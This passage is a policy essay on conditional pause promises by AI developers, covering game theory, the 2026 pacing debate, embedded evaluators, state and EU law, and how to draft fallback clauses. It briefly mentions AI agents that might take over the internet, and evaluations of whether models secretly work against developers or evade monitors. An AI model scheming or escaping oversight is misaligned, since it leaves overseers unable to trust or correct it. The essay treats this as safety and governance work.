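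If Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival, it has no firm duty to delay, although it says it might pause anyway. This fits the argument behind the 2026 rewrite, that stopping alone may not help. But it also means that one careless company can release Anthropic from a duty it would otherwise have, even if nine other rivals are careful. The bottom row may be the usual case, since Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

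### Two developers and a conditional promise

Suppose two equally advanced developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause for a year to build a safeguard. The invented numbers measure how well the year turns out for each, counting both profit and safety. A's number comes first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| A continues | 7, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both developers would rather pause together than race. But if B continues, A gets 4 by continuing and 0 by pausing, so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will pause with probability p, pausing gives it 10p on average and continuing gives it 7p + 4(1 − p). Pausing is better if p is above 4/7, or about 57 percent.

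A can avoid the risk of getting 0 by promising to pause if B does. If B believes this promise, it expects 10 from pausing and 4 from continuing, so it pauses. One conditional promise is therefore enough to get both to pause, as long as it is credible and B moves first.

If two developers each promise to pause if the other does, they keep their promises if both pause, but also if both continue. Each can therefore wait indefinitely for the other to pause first without breaking its promise.

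A developer that demands proof of its rival's pause will wait longer to pause itself. Suppose the best evidence A can get would make it 70 percent sure that B has paused. That is above the 57 percent threshold, so A should pause. But if A's policy requires "clear" or "strong" evidence, A may wait until it is 95 percent sure. If B does the same, they will keep racing even though both would prefer to stop and have good enough reason to.

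One solution is for each developer to make its promise depend on the other's promise instead of the other's conduct. For example, A promises to pause on 1 March if B has published the same commitment by then. Because the commitments are public, neither developer needs to inspect the other before the start date. Many treaties similarly take effect once enough countries have ratified them.

A could also pause first for a short trial period. If A stops for an eighth of the year, about six and a half weeks, and B then joins, A gets 8.75. If B doesn't join and A resumes, A gets 3.5. A would get 4 by never pausing, so the trial is worthwhile if B is more than about 10 percent likely to follow. This assumes that losing an eighth of a year does only an eighth as much harm to A as losing all of it. If B's models are speeding up B's own research, the harm could be greater.

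Neither solution is enough if a developer would rather exploit a pause than join it. If the 7 in the table were 12, continuing would be better for A whatever B did, so A would sign B's promise and then train in secret. The pause would hold only if B could find out soon enough. If B noticed after three months and resumed, A would get 12 for a quarter of the year and 4 for the rest, an average of 6, and would have done better to keep its word. A gains from cheating if it can hide it for more than nine months, or for less time if it keeps the advantage it gained.

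False alarms are a problem too. Suppose evaluators check B every month, and each check has a 5 percent chance of wrongly suggesting that B is cheating. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46 percent, so if A has promised to resume at the first sign of cheating, it would end nearly half of all honest pauses in that time. A better clause would give B a few days to answer the evidence.

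### The dispute of autumn 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole AI industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident might be capable of taking over the internet. He thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk, whereas he had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to be worth studying for these dangers.

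Amodei calls this "pacing" and says it does not mean halting training or technical progress. In his plan, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others did. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. So the step Anthropic takes alone makes its conduct easier to check, but most of the slowing depends on others. Amodei adds that some useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law is a likely obstacle, since courts and regulators are generally suspicious of agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

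Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf objected to the industry policing itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The objection has some force, because a slowdown that applies equally to everyone tends to preserve the current ranking, so a company in second place has reason to ask whether the leader is really slowing down. A week after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents, which would help answer that question.

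At the end of October, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) argued in *Against SURA* against a view he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". This view holds that careful companies must stop regardless of what their rivals do and that their employees should quit, but it has no plan for what happens if the race goes on. Alexander would much prefer a global pause, ideally lasting decades, but he thinks it may well fail and wants to protect a fallback that he calls Plan C.

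Under Plan C, the leading companies that take the danger seriously agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts. They use the time for alignment research and release their system just before a less careful company catches up. Alexander wants the pause to come late so that the most advanced AIs can help with the research. If the careful companies had already stopped for good, they would have no lead to use for this.

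Plan C closely resembles Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead, and it depends on the same uncertain evidence. Suppose two companies believe they are six months ahead of a careless rival but are actually four months ahead. If they delay for all six months, the rival overtakes them. If they know their estimate could be wrong by several months, they may dare to delay for only two, which leaves much less time for research than their lead seems to offer.

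Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving proposed that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research too. The company would define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. Its staff would move to alignment work and products instead of losing their jobs. If other developers did not pause in response, the company would resume training.

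This is the short trial pause from the example, and it avoids Alexander's main objection because it includes a plan for what happens if the race continues. Irving also disputes the idea that a conditional promise is easier to get from a company than a pause. A company that promises to stop if its rivals do has to act on ambiguous evidence about their behaviour and intentions, which companies seldom do. Anthropic's appendix supports him, since the company admits there that it will often have to guess.

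But Irving's plan still leaves some ambiguity. When the trial ends, the company must decide whether anyone has followed, and a rival may have paused its largest training run while continuing other research. The plan's advantage is that the company has already stopped while it is unsure, instead of racing until it has evidence, so its rivals have something definite to respond to.

Other critics objected to Plan C itself. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that a global pause might fail and that somebody should prepare for that. But he thought that reasonable calls for companies to stop would probably help even Plan C, and that people needed a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) argued that Plan C was in practice the same as racing, because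 companies that see themselves as the good side accelerate now so they can be careful later.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander said that his first choice was a mutual pause including governments and his second was a pause among the most careful companies. He accepted that these companies might fail to agree on a pause. That is a large concession, because without an agreement they would have raced to build a lead that they may then use up competing with one another. Plan C would be more convincing if the companies had published the terms of their joint pause in advance, including who measures the lead.

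### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei and Altman both published new proposals on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed legislation that would, among other things, make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve later ones. Under such a law, no developer would have to pause before its rivals, at least within one country.

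Anthropic also slowed down a little without waiting for anyone else. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. It also adopted its own 14-day waiting period. Both measures show that a developer can accept some delay without a promise from its rivals.

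In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated how much these measures delay dangerous AI. The figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and those for waiting periods assume that the rule stays in force.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
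|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the later training run can probably start from better methods. A rival that wanted to match Anthropic would need to know what had stopped as well as for how long, because two companies could each announce a six-week pause and give up very different amounts of progress.

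The AI Futures Project recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the offer to negotiate is serious. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, the group recommends resuming development as slowly as possible without letting China win. It doubts that a slowdown in one country would be enough, because it thinks safety will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

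Like Irving's plan, this one starts with a pause and makes resuming development the fallback. It is weaker if a rival can prolong the talks while it keeps training models. The Chinese government could gain ground by never quite refusing an agreement, and American negotiators would have to decide whether slow progress showed bad faith. A fixed date for reviewing the pause would limit the damage, although a rival could stall until then.

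OpenAI's proposal depends most heavily on what others agree to. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman, Greg Brockman and the company call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each agreed threshold. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control over the future, and that it thinks every leading developer should be willing to say the same.

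A shared threshold would remove much of the guesswork in Anthropic's appendix, because each developer would stop at the same measured point and would not have to estimate how careful the others are overall. To tell when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. The first check would then concern how well people can monitor the model. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary by the website ai-today.org, reports that OpenAI has specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence a developer would need to pass. Without those, no developer can tell when it would have to stop or whether a rival had complied.

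The proposals also differ in what happens if nobody agrees. Under Amodei's and OpenAI's, developers keep training while negotiations continue, apart from any delay they choose. Under Irving's and the AI Futures Project's, at least one side has stopped training. Someone who thinks agreement is likely can reasonably prefer to keep training until then, to avoid falling behind rivals without getting anything in return. But if they think each side will wait for the other, they should prefer to start with a pause, even a short one.

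### What happened to conditional climate targets

Governments tried matching clauses long before AI developers did. In 2007 the European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 20 percent below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever anyone else did. It offered to make the cut 30 percent if other developed countries committed to comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries made an adequate contribution.

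The main chance to trigger the offer came with the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009. The United States pledged to cut emissions to about 17 percent below their 2005 level, which meant only about 4 percent below their 1990 level. China pledged to reduce emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 percent, which allowed its total emissions to rise. Whether these pledges were comparable to Europe's depended on the starting year, each country's wealth and whether total emissions were the right measure. The EU never moved to the 30 percent target, but its emissions in 2020 were still around 30 percent below 1990, partly because of the pandemic. The higher target was therefore probably less of a sacrifice than it had seemed.

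Australia pledged emissions cuts in three tiers, all measured against its emissions in 2000. It would cut emissions by 5 percent by 2020 unconditionally. It would cut them by up to 15 percent if major developing economies agreed to restrain their emissions substantially and advanced economies made commitments comparable to Australia's. It would cut them by 25 percent if the world agreed on a deal ambitious enough to keep greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at or below a stated level.

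In February 2014 the Climate Change Authority, an independent public body that advised the government, concluded that the conditions for going beyond 5 percent had been met. It recommended 15 percent, plus another 4 points that Australia could cover with surplus credits from an earlier period. The government, which had taken office the previous September and was trying to abolish the Authority, kept the target at 5 percent.

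The two cases failed at different points. In Europe, governments could argue that others had not done enough. In Australia, an official body found that others had done enough to justify a higher target, but the government that would have to make the extra cuts also decided whether to accept the finding. The government had changed since Australia first made the offer, much as a developer's leadership or priorities might change after it makes a promise but before the promise's condition is met.

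Climate targets were also an easier case than AI. Countries publish their emissions every year, and a country that cuts alone may lose some industry but does not let a rival take over the world's energy supply. An AI developer's safeguards are mostly secret, and it may believe that if it lost the lead for a few months, it would never regain it. Governments could not agree on which emissions cuts were comparable, and developers will find it even harder to agree on which safeguards are.

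The EU and Australia both met the unconditional part of their promises. Countries that doubted the higher offer could still rely on that part, and it gave each government a result from its policy even though the matching clause had no effect. An AI developer could similarly promise a short pause whatever its rivals do and a longer one if they also pause.

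## Who decides that a trigger has been met, and who can enforce the fallback?

AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, whether the safeguards are good enough and whether to rewrite the policy. Australia's government had similar control over its climate target. It could reject the finding that would have raised the target because nobody else had the power to act on it. In 2026, outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and officials in California and the European Union gained the power to penalise some broken commitments.

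### Who decides inside the companies

At Anthropic, staff experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the report is adequate and which development and release plans can go ahead. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets its wording and receives complaints that the company has broken it. An employee who disputes a ruling that a model has not crossed a threshold could therefore end up complaining to the person who made it.

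Anthropic has some protection against this. Employees can complain anonymously to someone other than the officer, and if the complaint is about the officer, at least one possible recipient must be a board member. The board hears about complaints every quarter. At least 200 employees see the Risk Report without redactions, so the two officers would have trouble hiding a generous reading of the evidence. Until July 2026, the rule was that all staff with ordinary clearance saw it. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sensible.

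The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, has powers beyond its right to be consulted on amendments. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewer. It can also appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors. Using that power could change the company's direction over several months, but it is a poor way to stop a training run within days.

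OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and resolves any doubt about whether the framework covers a model. Its members serve one-year terms. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on how to respond to the group's findings. The group also recommends amendments to the framework, and the chief executive decides whether to adopt them. OpenAI's board can reverse that decision, but an amendment stands if the board does nothing, whereas at Anthropic an amendment fails unless the board approves it.

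The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can halt a release even if OpenAI's own rules would allow it. The Foundation is the nonprofit that controls the company, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured terms giving the committee this power when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. However, no finding about a model obliges the committee to use the power, whereas a fallback tier is supposed to be mandatory.

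### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute in February 2026 concerned who interprets OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. It had no firm proof that the model was at that level but could not rule it out. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, alleged that the framework required safeguards against a misaligned model and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

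Fortune reported that OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that was High in cybersecurity and also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and the Safety Advisory Group agreed with that assessment. The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could establish that the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier and weaker model had already led rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

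In the framework's table of requirements, the safeguards column for High cybersecurity includes protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" is in the neighbouring column, which describes the harm that could result. OpenAI therefore treated a condition in the description of the harm as a condition on the duty. This reading isn't absurd, because a model without autonomy may not need a safeguard against harm that only an autonomous model could cause.

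But an appendix to the framework makes OpenAI's reading hard to accept. It includes a model's lack of autonomous capability among the claims OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with misalignment. If a lack of autonomy released OpenAI from the duty, there would be no reason to list it as a way of meeting the duty. The better reading is that OpenAI could have complied by arguing that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous, but only if it made the argument with evidence in a formal safeguards report that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed.

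The practical difference may be small unless OpenAI's evidence was doubtful. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule this out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because tests had not demonstrated any. Applying the cybersecurity standard to autonomy as well would probably have required the safeguards.

The Midas Project's complaint was also a little too broad. The specific requirement concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI, so a critic would need to know how widely staff were using the model, which is harder to find out than a release date. The Midas Project still had the better argument on the text. It also alleged a breach of California's new AI safety law, which had been in force for about five weeks. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

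### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Outsiders could argue about GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had published the relevant text and its reasoning. Evaluators who work inside a company can see more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. METR will publish its own risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto them but can require METR to redact certain sensitive material.

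The right to publish evaluators' findings was hard to settle. Two days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could make public, because they feared exposing trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, since a full account of a training run would help competitors. But a company can also call embarrassing evidence a trade secret, and readers of a redacted report can't check whether the removed material was one.

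An earlier METR review of Anthropic shows how an evaluator can reveal uncertainty that a developer's public statement leaves out. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR found the private version of Anthropic's report less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

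Under Anthropic's policy, a model can count as "highly capable" if the pace of progress doubles. The 1.97 figure does not measure quite the same thing, because the policy's test compares progress with a historical trend and takes into account whether further acceleration is likely. Still, a small change in method could move a company from 1.97 to above two. If Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold, it would have to obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report, and its promise to delay could apply if it had a clear lead. Only Anthropic can reach the conclusion that triggers these duties, though METR can tell the public how close the figure is.

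OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November, each with a particular subject: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors missed.
- Apollo, with six people for four months, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
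- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing some of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment and controls the wording of its report, though OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information. Transluce may disclose which access requests OpenAI refused, but it cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. It also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

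The ban on publishing results about internal models matters for fallback duties because OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level applies during development, before the public has heard of the model. If Transluce found in January that an unreleased model was dangerous, it could not publish the result, but it could raise the matter with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its complete report.

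*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a different restriction on Apollo, which cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might say that managers ignored a warning. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no other evidence, readers will learn only that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how the refusal limited Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI cannot demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

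In September, OpenAI's chief executive promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of that promise, and many safety researchers said much the same in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They are right about the current terms. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not finalised the details.

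None of the published terms lets an evaluator pause training, block a release or declare that a model has crossed a threshold. An evaluator can, however, make it riskier for a company to hide that a trigger has been met. Transluce comes closest to enforcement because it can take evidence to a committee that can halt a release, but the directors decide whether to act on it.

### California, New York and the European Union

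California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework describing, among other things, their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their safeguards, and how they review both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

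SB 53 lets each developer decide what its framework commits it to, so a framework with no pause in it can be legal. But the law also requires the developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a company that writes down a fallback and then ignores it has broken the law. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A single fine of that size would hardly change the company's decision in the earlier example of a $40 million safeguard, though the reputational damage from losing the case might.

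Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. The law imposes no waiting period before the change takes effect, so a company could amend a fallback and release the model the next day. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter on this point, because the company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It protects employees responsible for managing that risk, who are the most likely to know that a company has missed a trigger, if they report serious dangers or violations.

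New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments brought it close to California's law, dropped the ban on release, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They also created an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours.

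The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it. A signatory agrees to continue developing or selling a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards or by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Unlike SB 53, the Code therefore prescribes a fallback, but the company still writes the criteria for acceptable risk.

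The European Commission does not have to accept the company's judgment. It can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to test it, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. The Commission can then require the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

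| Rule | In force | Must a developer follow its own framework? | Changing the framework | Maximum fine | Can officials order a model off the market? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Yes | Publish the change and the reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Yes | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
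| EU AI Act and Code | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Yes, if it signed the Code | Send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days | 3 percent of revenue or €15 million | Yes |

The Commission's powers are new, and withdrawing a product from the EU market is poorly suited to a danger that arises during training, because the developer could still be training the product's successor in California.

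### One document for the law and another for the promises

A developer's legal duty to follow its framework covers only the document it designates for that purpose. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework remains a separate statement of the company's own approach, including practices that OpenAI says "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from its compliance documents, and the policy refers readers to those documents for the definitions in SB 53.

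OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework use almost the same words to describe the highest level of cyber capability (Critical in the former, Tier 3 in the latter), but only the Preparedness Framework attaches a duty to halt. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds enough safeguards, and it may continue developing a model whose remaining risk is acceptable. A prosecutor who thought OpenAI had ignored its duty to halt would therefore struggle to enforce that duty under SB 53, because the law makes the Frontier Governance Framework the binding text.

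The Midas Project's complaint would also be harder to bring now. The legal document names no particular safeguard for large-scale internal use and promises only "appropriate" measures for the model and its deployment. It mentions that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, but describes this as a precaution the company has taken. Under a firm rule, OpenAI would have had to treat Astra as Tier 3 from the day it published its doubts.

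The two documents are not completely separate. The Frontier Governance Framework states that together they describe OpenAI's practices, and it refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who makes decisions. A court might treat that appendix as part of the binding text. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk also applies wherever a developer makes them, so a company that publicly promised a halt while planning to ignore it would not be protected just because the promise was in the other document.

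Companies have fair reasons for keeping two documents. Legal definitions differ from their own: SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while the Preparedness Framework's is thousands. A company may also want to try demanding rules without risking a lawsuit whenever one is badly drafted. If every ambitious promise became legally binding, companies would probably make fewer of them. But keeping two documents means companies can be penalized for breaking their vaguer promises and not their precise ones.

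The amendment rules differ too. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the compliance document and presents material ones to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in the EU. OpenAI also has a true contrary-to-duty obligation to draft and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed the EU Code.

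### Enforcing a public promise as consumer law

A promise outside the legal document may still be enforceable if it misleads customers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has long used this power against companies that break their own privacy policies. In the best-known case, the FTC accused Facebook of sharing information that the company had told users they could keep private, and in 2012 Facebook accepted an order to stop. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but in 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating the order.

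In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A subpoena is a request for evidence, not a finding, and the inquiry may end without any case about a safety policy.

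The FTC could bring a deception case more easily over some promises than others. It has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. A customer who pays for a model might well care that the company promised not to release it before its safeguards were ready. It is harder to argue that the customer relied on a promise to pause training of a future model. Anthropic's published goals are harder still to enforce because the company describes them as nonbinding. It would face more legal risk if it gave itself a good grade for a goal it had missed. Because breaking a firm promise is riskier under consumer law than breaking a weak one, a cautious lawyer may weaken the promise.

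On 12 November, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

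That law lets a court order a business to stop an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice, so in principle a judge could order a halt, which no evaluator can do. A private plaintiff must first have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made this requirement easier for organisations to meet in 2023, when it held that the costs of responding to a practice that threatens an organisation's existing mission can count as such a loss. The plaintiffs must then persuade a judge that building these models is unfair in itself, which asks much more of a court than enforcing a commitment the company wrote.

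The suit also uses the companies' candour against them, because an executive who has publicly warned of catastrophe has given the plaintiffs better evidence than one who kept quiet. A narrower case, over a specific duty that a company had published and then ignored, would avoid this drawback and would probably have a better chance of succeeding. But the plaintiff would have to prove both that the trigger had been met and that the company had failed to act, and most of that evidence is inside the companies.

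### The White House accord

In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, one of the accord's pledges is to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As described, this is a primary obligation with no fallback, no deadline, no minimum level of access, and no consequence for a company that finds no evaluator or restricts one too tightly.

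Anthropic mentioned the accord when it gave METR's staff employee-like access. OpenAI presented its programme as a way to keep its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible even though the programme falls short of the chief executive's separate promise. Both companies can be right, because "partner" covers both a six-person team with company laptops and a six-week visit to review selected tests. A company could also use the word for an evaluator it asked to check one minor claim.

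The FTC might treat a public fallback pledge as a statement to consumers, but it would first have to identify a specific promise the company had broken. A pledge could also include a clause like the one in the Bangladesh Accord that gave unions a right to arbitration. The clause could name who may complain, such as an evaluator whose access the company had cut off, and someone outside the company to rule on the complaint.

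## How could a fallback clause be written so that it is hard to evade?

Here is an invented but typical fallback clause:

> If adequate safeguards are not available, we will take appropriate interim measures.

A developer could keep this promise while doing almost nothing, because it decides whether its safeguards are adequate and which measures are appropriate, and it never has to replace those measures with better ones. Nine changes would close most of these loopholes. In the examples below, the developer has to protect a dangerous model's weights to security standard S, which costs $40 million.

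### The trigger

The first change replaces "adequate" with an observable trigger. The fallback applies when a model scores 60 percent or more on a named test of its ability to help with biological weapons and the protection of its weights falls short of S. The developer can then no longer dismiss a worrying result by calling its existing protection good enough.

A developer could still avoid the result by not running the test, so the clause also needs a testing schedule, and a missed test has to count as reaching the trigger score of 60. Some companies already promise a schedule. The South Korean company Naver tests every three months or when performance rises sixfold, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI. The trigger score should also be lower than the level at which evaluators expect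 real danger, because a model can improve between tests.

The second change in the rewritten clause is to have the test run by an outside assessor whom the developer cannot dismiss during a fixed term. A team with a launch date to meet has reasons to choose easy questions or to find a mistake in the marking when the score is 61. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, ask whether the people who implement a policy are safe from interference by others with competing interests, such as the product team. An internal safety team might meet that standard, but it usually reports to the same chief executive as the product team.

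### The response

"We will take" sets no deadline, so a developer could accept the assessor's finding and then spend three months deciding what to do about it. Under the third change, the fallback starts 24 hours after the finding and, like the reserve pollution controls in the US Clean Air Act, needs no further approval.

The fourth change requires measures that the developer was not already using. Otherwise it could copy Arizona, which offered roads it had already paved.

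New measures may still be too cheap. If isolated storage for the weights costs $20 million, a developer that weighs only costs will choose it over S. The fifth change adds a pause in training, which in this example costs $1 million a day in lost sales. But a developer could pause for an afternoon and then resume, so the sixth change requires the pause to last until the assessor confirms that the weights meet S. If S takes 60 days to install, the developer loses $60 million in sales and still has to spend $40 million on S. Even if S takes only a week, the developer loses $47 million in total, plus the cost of the interim measures, compared with $40 million if it had S ready on time.

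During the pause, customers can still use the existing model while interim measures protect it. Without a deadline, those measures could stay in place for years, as earplugs did in noisy American factories. The seventh change limits interim measures to 60 days, after which the developer has to withdraw the model.

### Notice and amendments

The eighth change requires the developer to publish the finding within two days, so that people outside the company can ask why if training continues. That is feasible, since OpenAI published its doubts about Astra the day after it formed them.

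The notice also has to be easy to find. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had dropped its early promise about ASL-4. A marked-up PDF linked from Anthropic's version-history page discussed the change, but the page itself did not highlight it, and most readers would not have known to look for it.

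The remaining way to evade the clause is to rewrite it before it applies. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities, and that the final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. xAI had only proposed those thresholds, but a developer could also drop thresholds from a policy in force. The ninth change delays any weakening amendment by 90 days but lets the developer tighten the clause immediately.

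With all nine changes, the clause reads:

> 1. If a model scores 60 percent or more on test T, we will protect its weights to security standard S.
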